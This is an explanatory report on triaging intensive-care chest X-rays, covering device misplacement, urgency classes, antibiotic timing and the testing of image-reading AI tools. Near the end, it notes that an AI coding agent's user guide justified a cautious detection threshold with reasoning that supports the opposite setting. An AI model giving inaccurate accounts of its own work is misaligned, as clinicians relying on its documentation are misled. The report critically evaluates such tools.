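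A feeding tube in the lung is an emergency even before feeding starts, because a nurse may connect the feed at any moment. The first step is to phone the bedside and ask staff to hold or stop the feed. They then remove it and take another radiograph in case the tube has caused a pneumothorax.

### Lines, drains, pacing wires and balloon pumps

A central line delivers drugs and fluids into a large vein near the heart. Its tip should lie just above the heart, in the superior vena cava, the vein that returns blood from the head and arms. A tip inside the heart can disturb the heart's rhythm or, rarely, perforate its wall. A tip that has crossed into the opposite arm's vein, or turned up into the neck, gives unreliable pressure readings and is poorly placed for infusing irritant drugs. Placement in an artery is the most dangerous, because drugs meant for a vein may then flow to the brain.

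Doctors sometimes leave behind the guide wire they use to thread a line into place. NHS England's provisional list for 2025/26 includes 26 retained guide wires or parts of them, compared with 16 misplaced gastric tubes. Not all of the wires came from central lines, but a wire left in the chest should be visible on a chest radiograph. A hospital should ask whether a product that checks "lines" has been trained or tested on images of retained wires.

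A pulmonary artery catheter, often called a Swan-Ganz catheter, passes through the heart to measure pressure in the lungs. Doctors float its tip outward, inflate a small balloon for the measurement, then deflate the balloon and pull the tip back to the main artery. A tip left too far out can block blood flow to part of the lung or tear the artery. Khan and colleagues say about a quarter of these catheters are misplaced.

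A break in the visible strip on a chest drain marks the last side hole. If that hole has slipped out under the skin, air can leak into the tissues. Drains for air should point up and forward, and those for fluid down and backward, but a single frontal film does not show how far forward a tube lies. The tip of a pacing wire should sit at the apex of the right ventricle, and because a frontal film does not show depth, a side view is needed to confirm that the tip has not gone through the wall. If the wire stops working, the heart monitor will show it before a film does.

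An intra-aortic balloon pump helps a failing heart by inflating in the aorta each time the heart relaxes. The tip belongs just beyond the aortic arch, near the level of the left main bronchus. If it is too high, it can block the artery to the left arm, and if it is too low, the balloon can cover the arteries to the bowel and kidneys. Khan and colleagues say the balloon appears as a dark spindle while the heart contracts, but they also describe it as deflated then. The spindle should therefore appear while the heart relaxes, and software should look for the tip marker.

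| Device | Emergent | Urgent | Can usually stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding tube | In the airway or lung | Coiled in the esophagus, or tip above the stomach | Tip in the stomach or upper bowel |
| Central line | In an artery, or in the heart with a disturbed rhythm | In the heart without symptoms; in a neck vein or the opposite arm's vein; retained guide wire | Tip slightly short of the superior vena cava, if it works and carries no irritant drugs |
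| Pulmonary artery catheter | Bleeding from the lung | Tip lodged far out in the lung | Tip in the main, right or left pulmonary artery |
| Chest drain | Not draining a pneumothorax in a ventilated patient | Side hole outside the chest; not draining infected fluid | Odd angle, but draining well |
| Pacing wire | Pacing fails in a patient who depends on it, or signs of perforation | Tip has moved but pacing still works | Tip unchanged and pacing reliable |
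| Balloon pump | Poor blood flow to an arm, the bowel or the kidneys | Too high or too low, with normal blood flow | Small shift within the target zone |

Several entries depend on facts the film doesn't show, such as the heart rhythm or the drugs running through a line. Software that analyzes only the film can identify the position and suggest a class, but ward staff have to decide the final class.

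### Why published misplacement rates differ so much

Eibschutz and colleagues, citing a 2020 review, give misplacement rates of 5–28% for endotracheal tubes, 3–20% for enteric (feeding) tubes and 2–7% for central lines. In the Portuguese audit, the rate for central lines was 30.6%, more than four times the review's upper figure of 7%.

During the audit period, from January 2014 to June 2015, the unit took 2,312 chest films across 572 admissions. For each admission, the researchers chose the first film that showed the largest number of devices, and 568 films remained after exclusions.

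| Device | Number | Misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Endotracheal tube | 418 | 19.9% |
| Subclavian line (under the collarbone) | 333 | 33.6% |
| Jugular line (in the neck) | 147 | 23.8% |

All the tracheostomy tubes, which enter through an opening in the neck, were in the right place. The researchers did not score feeding tubes, drains or pacemakers, because a single frontal film was not enough to judge them. One observer did most of the scoring. The paper describes this observer as "from the ICU" but elsewhere stresses that the evaluators came from outside it, so it is unclear how independent the readings were.

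Different definitions of correct placement probably explain much of the gap. Moreira and colleagues counted a central line as correct only if its tip lay in the superior vena cava between two landmarks. Khan and colleagues accept any position from the last valves of the neck or arm veins down to the heart. A tip a few centimeters short of the superior vena cava is therefore misplaced by the Faro definition but correct by Khan and colleagues' definition. The criteria also differ for feeding tubes. Khan and colleagues want the tip in the small bowel, while the Portuguese criteria accept the stomach for an ordinary nasogastric tube.

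The misplacement rate also depends on whether a study counts patients or films. If a patient has one film a day for ten days, and the breathing tube is too deep on the first and correct on the other nine, the rate is one in one by patient and one in ten by film. Before using a vendor's misplacement rate to predict alerts, a hospital should ask what target position, tolerance and unit of counting the vendor used, then repeat the count on its own films.

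### What a false alarm costs

False alarms about breathing tubes can injure patients. Suppose software flags 100 tubes as too deep, but 30 of them are at the 5 cm target. If staff pull every tube back by 3 cm, those 30 will be at 8 cm, above the upper limit. Some of those tubes may then come out when a nurse turns the patient or the patient coughs. Each accidental removal may mean an emergency intubation, in which the tube has a 1-in-18 chance of entering the esophagus first.

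An alert should therefore prompt a check before anyone moves the tube. Staff can compare the depth mark at the patient's teeth with the one in the notes and look at the position of the head. If the mark has not changed and the chin was down on the film, the tube may not need adjusting. The alert should state the measured distance and show the tip on the image, so that the doctor can see at once if the software measured from the wrong place.

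Repeating the film is less harmful than replacing a tube or line, but staff have to lift or roll the patient onto a detector again, which can dislodge tubes, and the new film joins the same reading list. A false alarm about a feeding tube interrupts feeding and drugs, and replacing the tube risks putting it into the lung. Replacing a correctly placed central line means another needle near the lung, which risks pneumothorax. Alerts about lines in particular should go to someone who can first check whether the line works and what is running through it.

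## Findings that can wait, and what moves a finding between classes

Leaked air and misplaced tubes account for most emergent findings on intensive-care chest films. The other common findings are fluid, infection, collapsed lung and old disease, and these can usually wait hours or weeks.

| Finding | Usual class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New patch that may be pneumonia | Urgent | The patient may need antibiotics the same day |
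| New or worsening pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) | Urgent | Oxygen can keep falling until doctors treat the cause |
| Collapse of a whole lobe | Urgent | Suction or physiotherapy can often reopen it |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | Actionable non-urgent | Small and moderate amounts seldom need draining the same day |
| Enlarged heart | Actionable non-urgent if new, not actionable if known | It may call for a heart scan, but a bedside film exaggerates the size |
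| Lung nodule | Actionable non-urgent | A few turn out to be cancer |
| Emphysema | Actionable non-urgent | The damage is permanent and needs care after the patient recovers |
| Thin strip of collapsed lung at the base | Not actionable | It is common after an anesthetic and often harmless |
| Old rib fracture | Not actionable | It has healed |

The classes for pneumonia, nodules, emphysema and old rib fractures come from the examples in the intensive-care scale. The other rows are suggestions based on the scale's definitions.

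### Why one white patch can belong to several classes

A healthy lung looks dark on an X-ray because it is full of air. Pneumonia fills the air sacs with pus, edema fills them with fluid from the blood, and collapse empties them. All three leave a white area, usually low in the lungs. *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part II)* (Khan, Al-Jahdali and colleagues, 2009) describes signs that help tell them apart. A collapsed lobe takes up less room, so the diaphragm and the fissures between lobes move toward it. Edema from heart failure usually affects both lungs and comes with a large heart and fluid around the lungs.

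These clues often fail in intensive care. Heart size is unreliable when the patient lies flat, and pneumonia from *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas* bacteria can spread evenly through both lungs and look like edema. So can acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), in which inflamed lungs leak fluid although the heart may be working normally. Severe illness can also mask the usual signs of infection, such as fever and a high white cell count. CT distinguishes pneumonia from collapse better than a film does (Toy, Siegel and Rubinowitz, 2022, *Imaging in the Intensive Care Unit*), but it requires moving the patient.

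Later films can also settle the question. Khan and colleagues say that bruised lung improves within 48 to 72 hours, that patches from inhaled stomach contents usually begin to clear by the third day, and that collapse often responds to more ventilation. Software could use these patterns if it had a series of earlier films, but on the first morning neither the software nor the radiologist has any.

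Collapse is most common in the left lower lobe, probably because the heart presses on its airway when a patient lies flat and because that airway is hard to suction. Readers easily miss the collapsed lobe because it lies behind the heart. The size of the shadow is a poor guide to urgency, because a mucus plug can cause a sudden fall in oxygen while the film still looks normal.

Edema can appear on the film before the patient has symptoms. Fluid first seeps into the tissue around the air sacs, typically when pressure in the lung veins reaches 25–30 mmHg, and enters the sacs themselves above about 30. Khan and colleagues report that signs of heart failure appear on the film before symptoms in 25–40% of patients whose heart has suddenly lost part of its blood supply. This is a good reason to class new edema as urgent even when the patient seems comfortable.

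A pleural effusion becomes urgent when there is pneumonia beside it. In hospital-acquired pneumonia, the fluid is more likely to be infected and to need draining.

### What a delay costs in pneumonia

Ventilator-associated pneumonia begins at least 48 hours after a patient goes on a ventilator. *Clinical importance of delays in the initiation of appropriate antibiotic treatment* (2002) followed 107 patients who had it in a St. Louis unit. Of these, 33 started antibiotics 24 hours or more after first meeting the diagnostic criteria. Infectweb's *Answer 13* (2018) reports death rates of 69.7% with a delay and 28.4% without. After adjustment for severity of illness and cancer, the odds of dying were 7.68 times as high in the delayed group.

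The paper's 95% confidence interval for that figure, 4.50 to 13.09, is probably too narrow. For cancer, the paper reports an odds ratio of 3.20 with an interval of 1.79 to 5.71 and a p-value of 0.044, but if that were a 95% interval, the p-value would be below 0.001. The numbers agree if the intervals cover one standard error on each side instead of about two. If so, the 95% interval for delay is about 2.7 to 22, so delay still looks harmful, but the size of the harm is very uncertain.

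Reading the films faster might not have helped most of these patients. Of the 33 delays, 25 happened because doctors wrote the order late. The other 74 patients still waited 12.5 hours on average, so saving an hour on the reading list would have removed only a small part of their wait.

More recent evidence suggests that some patients can safely wait for antibiotics. *Immediate vs. culture-initiated antibiotic therapy in suspected non-severe ventilator-associated pneumonia* (Martin, Forveille and colleagues, 2024) compared two periods in a French unit. In 2019 doctors gave antibiotics as soon as they had taken lung samples, and in 2022 they waited for bacteria to grow in the laboratory unless the patient got worse.

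| | Immediate (44 patients) | Waiting (43 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from sample to antibiotics | 0.5 hours | 23.8 hours |
| Deaths within 28 days | 11 | 11 |
| Effective antibiotics, or none when none were needed | 63.6% | 88.4% |

The study was small, and its confidence interval includes both a halving and a doubling of the risk of death. Nine patients in the later group had COVID-19 and none in the earlier one. Martin and colleagues excluded patients with shock, severe ARDS or a weakened immune system, so the result does not apply to the people most likely to die from a delay.

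Other studies conflict, partly because doctors treat the sickest patients first. *Timing of Antibiotics in ICU Pneumonia* (Yayan and Rasche, 2026) found more deaths among patients who received antibiotics within three hours of admission to intensive care, but adjusted only for age and sex. *Timing of Antimicrobial Therapy after Identification of Ventilator-Associated Condition* (Amaral and Holder, 2014) found no link between timing and death in 81 treated episodes, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.11 to 4.48). According to the review *Empirical Antibiotic Therapy for Ventilator-Associated Pneumonia*, the best evidence for treating at once comes from infected mice, nearly all of which died when treatment started four to eight hours late.

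A randomized trial should give a better answer. Tundra Space's *Immediate Versus Substantiated Antibiotic Therapy in Suspected Non-Severe Ventilator-Associated Pneumonia*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists a target of 686 patients, a start date of November 2025 and an end date of February 2029.

Until then, urgent is a reasonable class for a possible new pneumonia. Even the doctors who waited for laboratory results took samples at once, so the limit of a few hours should apply to examining the patient and taking the samples. Shock moves the finding up to emergent, because the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international guidelines recommend antibiotics within an hour. Software that analyzes only the film cannot apply that rule, because the film does not show blood pressure.

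A patch on the film does not establish pneumonia. In a study by Martin and colleagues, doctors suspected pneumonia only when a patient had a new or changing patch and at least three clinical signs, such as fever and thick secretions. Laboratory tests still confirmed it in only 56 of 87 patients.

### Nodules that nobody follows up

The danger with a nodule is that nobody follows it up. In *Failures in communication or follow-up of unexpected significant radiological findings*, HSIB, England's former patient-safety investigator, describes a 76-year-old woman who went to an emergency department with chest pain. Doctors took a chest X-ray, treated her for a heart attack and sent her home. The X-ray report came 12 days after the film and raised possible lung cancer. The hospital's letters never arrived, and nobody acted on its email. Three months later her family doctor found the report while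 looking into her weight loss and cough. She died just over two months after the hospital confirmed the cancer, and nobody can know whether earlier treatment would have saved her.

HSIB counted 41 serious incidents in England between April 2017 and mid-May 2018 in which lung cancer was diagnosed late because nobody had acted on a scan or film. New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner examined a similar case, in which nobody acted on a recommendation for a CT scan of a lung mass. The Commissioner faulted the physician and the hospital service but not the radiologists.

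Larger counts come from CT, which shows nodules far better than a bedside film. *Follow Up of Incidental High-Risk Pulmonary Nodules on Computed Tomography Pulmonary Angiography* (2019) identified 259 patients at three Toronto hospitals with new nodules that might need another scan. Radiologists explicitly recommended one for 65 of them, and 35 of the 65 did not have it on time. Those 35 included both patients later diagnosed with lung cancer. Patients were more likely to have the scan on time if their discharge summary mentioned it.

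Discharge summaries often leave nodules out. The Hospitalist describes a study of 208 inpatients with nodules that needed follow-up. Only 48 of their discharge summaries (23%) mentioned the nodules. Doctors included the nodule more often when the radiologist had recommended further checks or had mentioned it in the summary of the radiology report. A draft radiology report should therefore name the nodule in its summary, with the follow-up test and a date.

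Most missed follow-up scans do no harm. The nationwide study *Pulmonary nodules in Denmark* found that more than 30% of patients had no follow-up CT within a year, and that 3.6% of all patients developed lung cancer in that time. Among patients without a CT who were alive and free of cancer a month after that year, the later risk was below 1%. This may be because doctors skipped the scan mainly in people at low risk, but cancers also take longer to be recorded when nobody looks for them.

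### False reports have a class too

The false report of edema mentioned earlier is urgent because it could lead to diuretics, which can lower the blood pressure of a patient already short of fluid. The class of a wrong detail also depends on what the ward would do differently. In the instructions that Huang and colleagues printed, reporting three nodules when there are two is actionable non-urgent, because it may affect follow-up. Describing edema as lopsided when it affects both lungs equally is not actionable, and neither is giving the wrong side for a small area of collapse. Giving the wrong location for an effusion is urgent, presumably because somebody might put a needle into the wrong side of the chest.

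The scale treats a false "stable" as not actionable if the rest of the statement is correct. That is too lenient for triage, because a new pneumonia that a draft calls "stable" could drop below the films that need attention the same day. Report-writing models learn from real reports, which often mention earlier films, so they sometimes compare a film with one that does not exist. Sorting software should ignore "stable" and "unchanged" unless the model that wrote the draft had the earlier film.

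### What moves a finding up or down

| Fact | Moves the finding up | Moves it down | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or known | Absent from the last film | The team already knows about it | Earlier films, patient record |
| Changing or stable | Growing | Unchanged or shrinking | Earlier films |
| Treatment | None, or getting worse despite it | Under way and working | Record; drains show on the film |
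| Recent surgery | Appears or grows when it should be fading | Expected at this stage | Record |
| Age | Unusual for the patient's age | Ordinary for it | Record |
| Reason for the film | Sudden worsening | Routine check | Request form |
| Other illness | Shock, few white cells, little spare lung capacity | None that matters | Record |

Age can change the class of a finding that never needs treatment in the intensive-care unit. Baharoon and colleagues class calcium in the wall of the aorta as expected in a 75-year-old, but say it may be actionable non-urgent in a 25-year-old because it is unusual at that age.

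A patient's other illnesses have a larger effect. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, an AI report left out a shadow at the base of the left lung that could have been collapse or pneumonia. The patient had neutropenic fever (a fever with too few of the white cells that fight bacteria), so the radiologist graded the omission urgent. When an AI report missed slight collapse at the base of another patient's left lung, the radiologist graded the omission not actionable.

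The patient's record can change whether the same finding warrants an alert, as these invented numbers show. Suppose a shadow at the lung base triples the odds of pneumonia. In a patient with no fever on the day after heart surgery, it might raise the chance of pneumonia from 2% to about 6%. In a patient with neutropenic fever, it might raise the chance from 30% to 56%. Missing a pneumonia also does more harm in the second patient. If a miss is 5 times as harmful as a false alarm in the surgical patient and 20 times as harmful in the neutropenic one, the rule given earlier sets the alert thresholds at 17% and 5%. The hospital should therefore alert the ward about the neutropenic patient but not the surgical one, although the two films are identical.

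An image-only system can identify the finding, its size, and any tubes and drains. It may also detect wires in the breastbone, which show that the patient has had heart surgery but not when. With earlier films, it can also distinguish new findings from old ones and growing findings from stable ones, if the patient was in a similar position each time. It has no information about fever, blood pressure, white cells, antibiotics, the reason for the film or what the team has already decided.

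A system without earlier films has to treat every finding as new, because assuming that findings are old would hide new pneumonias. This produces many unnecessary flags. If 150 of 1,000 films show a new urgent finding and another 300 show an old one that looks the same, two-thirds of the urgent flags will be for old findings. Connecting the software to the image archive would therefore be a sensible first step, followed by giving it access to the request form, which often states the reason for the film.

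### Ten films from one morning

These patients are invented, and all ten films are abnormal.

| Film | What it shows | Context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dense patch at the base of the right lung, new since yesterday | On a ventilator for six days after a stroke. Fever, thick secretions and a rising need for oxygen, but normal blood pressure. |
| 2 | Deep, dark corner at the base of the left lung, new since yesterday | On a ventilator, with no chest drain. A doctor put a line into a vein under the left collarbone last night. |
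| 3 | Faint shadow at the base of the left lung | Had heart surgery yesterday and is breathing unaided. No fever, and oxygen is normal. |
| 4 | Haze in both lungs, new since yesterday | Received several liters of fluid overnight. Needs more oxygen this morning. |
| 5 | Breathing tube in the right main bronchus, left lung white | Staff replaced the tube at four in the morning. Oxygen is falling. |
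| 6 | Nodule, about 1 cm, in the right upper lobe | A 58-year-old smoker recovering from pancreatitis. Moves to an ordinary ward today. |
| 7 | Moderate effusion on the left, unchanged for three days | Has heart failure and is taking diuretics. Needs less oxygen each day. |
| 8 | Calcium in the aorta and an old rib fracture | Aged 75. The film was to check a feeding tube, which is in the stomach. |
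| 9 | Small crescent of air under the diaphragm | Had keyhole surgery on the gallbladder yesterday. A surgeon examined the abdomen this morning and found it soft. |
| 10 | White triangle behind the heart, new since yesterday | On a ventilator with thick secretions. Needs slightly more oxygen than yesterday. |

| Class | Film | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | 5 | The left lung is getting no air, and pulling the tube back may fix it within minutes |
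| Emergent | 2 | Probable pneumothorax with no drain, which the ventilator can put under tension |
| Urgent | 1 | Probable pneumonia, but no shock; take samples and decide on antibiotics |
| Urgent | 4 | Probable edema from too much fluid; examine the patient before giving diuretics |
| Urgent | 10 | Collapse of the left lower lobe; suction and physiotherapy may reopen it |
| Actionable non-urgent | 6 | Put the nodule and a date for a CT scan in today's transfer summary |
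| Actionable non-urgent | 7 | The treatment is working; check the effusion on the next film |
| Actionable non-urgent | 9 | Gas left over from surgery; check that it shrinks |
| Not actionable | 3 | Slight collapse is expected on the day after heart surgery |
| Not actionable | 8 | Both findings are old and ordinary at 75 |

Film 3 becomes urgent if the patient has a fever and few white cells after chemotherapy. The shadow may then be pneumonia, and this patient has little defense against it.

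Film 7 becomes urgent if the patient develops a fever and a new patch of pneumonia beside the effusion. The fluid may be infected, so a doctor should examine it with ultrasound and probably take a sample the same day. Software that compared only the effusion's size with the previous day's would still classify the effusion as unchanged.

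## Testing image-reading AI class by class

Two of the ten example films showed emergent findings, one a breathing tube in the right main bronchus and the other a probable pneumothorax at the base of the left lung. Software can move these films to the front of the queue only if it can detect the finding on each, so testing starts with a list of the findings the product can report.

### Which emergent findings the software can report

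An accurate system can fail at this step. The intensive-care model behind *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* was trained on 122,294 bedside radiographs and agreed closely with the majority vote of six radiologists (kappa 0.86). It grades heart size, congestion, effusion, opacities and atelectasis, none of which is emergent on the intensive-care scale.

A second system, Fujifilm's commercial program CXR-AID, is designed to detect nodules, consolidation and pneumothorax. It marks suspicious areas with a colored heat map but does not show which of the three it has found, according to *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*. A marked area could therefore be a nodule, which can wait for weeks, or a pneumothorax, which needs attention within the hour.

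The table compares both with the seven-finding classifier described earlier and with CARE-X, a newer model.

| System | Pneumothorax | Free air in the abdomen | Breathing tube too deep | Feeding tube in the lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aachen model | No | No | No | No |
| Seven-finding classifier | Yes | No | No | No |
| CXR-AID | Yes, but unnamed | No | No | No |
| CARE-X | Yes | Yes | As "abnormal placement" | As "abnormal placement" |

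### Five rare findings in a cardiac unit

Ranjit, Porya and colleagues (2026) tested CARE-X on several emergent findings that occurred at realistic rates. CARE-X is a vision-language model with an added classifier that returns a score for a named finding, so a hospital can choose the threshold. The test used 1,047 films from a cardiac intensive-care unit at Narayana Health, an Indian hospital network, labeled from senior radiologists' signed reports. Two other vision-language models, MedGemma and CheXOne, answered the same questions with yes or no.

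Each pair of figures gives sensitivity and specificity in percent. The last column is the share of CARE-X's flags that would be correct in this unit.

| Finding | Films with it | CARE-X | CheXOne | MedGemma | Correct CARE-X flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumoperitoneum | 27 (2.6%) | 89 / 94 | 67 / 98 | 0 / 100 | 28% |
| Shifted mediastinum | 30 (2.9%) | 83 / 86 | 80 / 78 | 100 / 53 | 15% |
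| Fracture | 37 (3.5%) | 62 / 64 | 41 / 90 | 5 / 100 | 6% |
| Pneumothorax | 54 (5.2%) | 83 / 75 | 85 / 72 | 52 / 73 | 15% |
| Misplaced tube or line | 38 of 869 (4.4%) | 66 / 77 | 3 / 97 | 18 / 87 | 12% |

MedGemma missed all 27 cases of free abdominal air, a possible sign of a perforated bowel. Because it never reported the finding, it was right on every film without free air, which was 97.4% of the total. CARE-X found 24 of the 27 cases but was right on about 94% of the films, so a buyer comparing overall accuracy would have chosen MedGemma.

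Ranjit and colleagues chose CARE-X's thresholds on the same films they used to score it, which usually overstates a model's performance. To measure the effect, they set the thresholds on two-thirds of the films and tested them on the remaining third, rotating through the three parts. Sensitivity for free air fell from 89% to 85%, a difference of one film, and the other figures barely changed. They could not run this check for tubes and lines because too few were misplaced. The comparison still favors CARE-X somewhat because the two models it was compared with gave text answers and had no threshold to adjust.

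The small number of cases is a bigger problem, because finding 24 of 27 is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 72% to 96%. The labels also come from reports on the films, so the pneumothorax figure is the share of reported cases that the AI found, and CT would probably have shown more pneumothoraces.

### What a flag means on a different ward

The likelihood ratio is a convenient way to work out the positive predictive value for a different ward:

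likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio.

CARE-X's positive likelihood ratio for free air is 14.83. In the Indian unit, the odds of free air before a flag were 27 to 1,020, or about 0.026. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives odds of 0.39 after a flag, or a chance of about 28%. On a ward where one film in 200 shows free air, a flag raises the odds from 0.005 to 0.075, or a chance of about 7%.

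Under the alert rule given earlier, a hospital that considers a miss 20 times as harmful as a false alarm should send an alert when the chance of the finding is above 5%. Free-air flags exceed that threshold on both wards. Pneumothorax flags, with a likelihood ratio of only 3.32, exceed it in the Indian unit, where they would be right 15% of the time, but not on a ward with one case in 200 films, where they would be right 1.6% of the time. CARE-X could reasonably send free-air alerts on a ward where its pneumothorax alerts should stay off or at least use a higher threshold.

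CheXOne's free-air flags are more reliable than CARE-X's, with a ratio of 33.5 and a 47% chance of being right in the Indian unit, but CheXOne misses a third of the cases. For an emergent finding, I expect most hospitals would prefer CARE-X's balance between missed cases and false alarms, as long as the alert only prompts someone to look again.

### Pneumothorax detectors on films of patients lying down

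Studies of these detectors usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen film with the finding a higher score than a randomly chosen film without it. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018), in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, trained networks on 13,292 radiologist-labeled films to detect moderate and large pneumothoraces, because those might be emergencies. Recent products score very well on small, selected sets of films. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2025), the software alone reached an AUROC of 0.965 on 125 films from one hospital.

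Comparison with CT is a harder test for AI. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* compared CXR-AID's readings of chest X-rays with CT scans taken within six hours of the X-ray. The patients were in emergency or intensive care at the University of Tokyo Hospital and were X-rayed lying on their backs. The researchers scored each side of the chest separately; 114 sides had a pneumothorax and 340 did not. CXR-AID's specificity was 94.3%.

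| Pneumothorax on CT | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.0% | 50.6–70.4% |
| Deeper than 35 mm | 97.4% | 83.6–99.6% |
| 35 mm or less | 44.9% | 33.3–57.1% |
| In the upper part of the lung | 69.5% | 59.3–78.1% |
| In the lower part of the lung | 37.5% | 27.3–48.8% |

The result for large air pockets is reassuring because they are the most likely to need a drain, but the result for the lower lung is not, because air often collects there when a patient lies flat. Film 31 would have been the hardest for the software, since the patient's only sign was a dark corner at the base of the left lung. The software was also much less likely to detect air pockets when the patient was rotated. Skin folds caused 10 of the 19 false alarms, and air pockets inside damaged lungs caused 4.

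The researchers excluded 22 sides of the chest because a doctor had inserted a drain after the X-ray but before the scan, which would have changed the size of the air pocket. This was reasonable, but those patients were probably among the most urgent. Of the remaining pneumothoraces, 44% already had a drain.

In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), an AI coding agent built detectors from clinicians' requests. One looks for air at the top of the lung. At the setting that raises fewer alerts, it falsely flagged only 0.71% of normal lung tops in films from Aachen. But a detector that looks only at the top of the lung will miss air that has collected only at the front or base. In at least a quarter of the Tokyo pneumothoraces, CT showed no gap at the very top.

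General-purpose AI models do much worse. *Evaluating AI Models for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2025) tested two of them on 2,000 public films, half with a pneumothorax. One found 57% of the cases, and 66% of its positive answers were correct. The other found 88%, and 55% of its positive answers were correct. The second model's higher detection rate doesn't by itself make it the better choice for triage, because it must also have flagged about 72% of the healthy films. If one film in 50 showed a pneumothorax, only about 2.4% of its flags would be right.

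None of these tests scored tension pneumothorax separately. Mediastinal shift is the closest finding in the Indian test, but it is a poor substitute because a collapsed lobe also causes it. A vendor that advertises detection of tension pneumothorax should be able to say how many such films it tested and who labeled them.

### The chest-drain shortcut

Many films with a pneumothorax also show a chest drain, because doctors insert one to treat it. A network trained on such films can perform well by learning to detect the drain. It then gives high scores to patients who already have treatment and low scores to those who still need it.

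*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) examined a collection in which most pneumothorax films contained drains, and found that performance on the films without drains was far worse than the overall result suggested. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reported AUROCs of 0.85 for pneumothorax films with drains and 0.77 for those without. Earlier work on a different collection had found 0.94 and 0.77.

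The clearest test on bedside-type films came from Munich, where Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) assembled 3,062 films of patients lying down for *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* and recorded which showed a drain. Drains appeared on 74.9% of films with a pneumothorax on one side and 12.7% of films without a pneumothorax. The researchers then scored prototype algorithms on separate groups of films.

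| Pneumothorax films tested | Earlier prototype | Final prototype |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| With a drain | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Without a drain | 0.601 | 0.831 |

The earlier prototype did worst at distinguishing untreated pneumothoraces from healthy lungs that had a drain. It performed no better than chance, whatever the size of the pneumothorax. The final prototype was trained on films on which annotators had outlined the air pocket, which made it more likely to use the lung edge. The outlines reduced the bias without removing it, and they didn't help much with pneumothoraces under 1 cm.

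Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network on films in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the others did not. Its AUROC was 0.995 for separating drained pneumothoraces from undrained lungs without pneumothorax. For separating untreated pneumothoraces from drained lungs without pneumothorax, it was 0.23, which means the network ranked the wrong film higher in 77% of pairs. Kina and Petersen created the imbalance on purpose, but Rueckel and colleagues found one in ordinary hospital films that was, if anything, stronger.

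Large pretrained image models also have this problem. Kina and Petersen trained a small classifier on top of two of them, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, leaving the models themselves unchanged. The AUROCs were about 0.9 on films where relying on the drain would give the right answer, but 0.57 and 0.64 on films where it would give the wrong one.

Their explanation is that the network learns a different starting probability for each group. If 75% of the drained patients in the training films have a pneumothorax, a drain alone justifies a high score. They corrected this after training by recalibrating the scores for films with and without drains to the same prevalence. This raised the first network's 0.23 to 0.73 but also lowered its 0.995 to 0.73. The correction works only if each film is labeled as with or without a drain. The exact figures are uncertain because the test set had only 100 films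 and a second network had labeled the drains.

In the project by Zhao and colleagues, a clinician warned the coding agent about drains before it built a general pneumothorax detector. The agent trained a drain detector, used it to label the training films, and rebalanced them. The pneumothorax detector's AUROC on films without drains rose in all five test collections, for example from 0.701 to 0.898 on films from Nagoya. The share of false alarms that came from films with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains had no effect.

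Removing the shortcut did not make that detector suitable for triage. At its default threshold it finds about 60% of pneumothoraces, or 68% on films without a drain. In the user guide, the agent justifies this cautious threshold by saying that a missed pneumothorax is more harmful than a false alarm, but that is a reason to lower the threshold.

Reliance on chest drains as a shortcut can also look like sex bias. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) investigated why pneumothorax detectors perform differently on men and women. The gap was significant when drains were distributed as in the original films, but not after their distribution was balanced. A hospital that tested only by sex would have found the gap but probably misidentified its cause.

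A hospital can expose the shortcut by marking which test films show a drain and calculating sensitivity separately for treated and untreated patients. Suppose software finds 95% of drained pneumothoraces and 50% of untreated ones. If three-quarters of the test cases have drains, its overall sensitivity is 84%, which looks acceptable even though the software misses half of the untreated cases, the ones it needs to find.

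### Tube-position tools

Eibschutz and colleagues collected the figures below from different studies, so the rows are not directly comparable. All the films came from retrospective collections.

| What the software had to find | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Critically misplaced breathing tube, intensive-care films | 100% | 99.2–100% |
| Any misplaced breathing tube, same films | 78.9–83.7% | 99.1–100% |
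| Breathing tube less than 1 cm from the carina | 93.9% | 97.7% |
| Severely misplaced breathing tube, another model | 65.9% | 98.9% |
| Breathing tube too low, a third model | 51.2–73.3% | 91.3–97.6% |
| Feeding tube in a bronchus | 79% | 98% |
| Feeding tube misplaced elsewhere | 59% | 87% |

The best tools reliably find the most dangerous breathing tubes, but the fourth row shows that a hospital can't assume this of every product. A tool with a low average error can also still put a tube in the wrong class. One model measured the distance from tube to carina with a median error of 0.60–0.66 cm, so about half its measurements were off by more than that. Because the classes are only 1 cm wide, the model could measure a tip 0.8 cm above the carina as 1.4 cm and class it as urgent instead of emergent. A hospital could reduce this risk by sending emergent alerts for any measured distance below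 1.5 cm and having the doctor check the film.

Central lines are harder for AI to assess than breathing tubes. Another tool found 98% of central lines, but radiologists had to move its tip marker by more than 2 cm on 10.6% of them, compared with 0.3% of breathing tubes.

The feeding-tube result is the most worrying. A tool that finds 79% of feeding tubes in a bronchus misses the other 21%, and a nurse who takes the lack of an alert as clearance may start the feed. An alert can be a reason to stop a feed, but the lack of one should never be a reason to start it.

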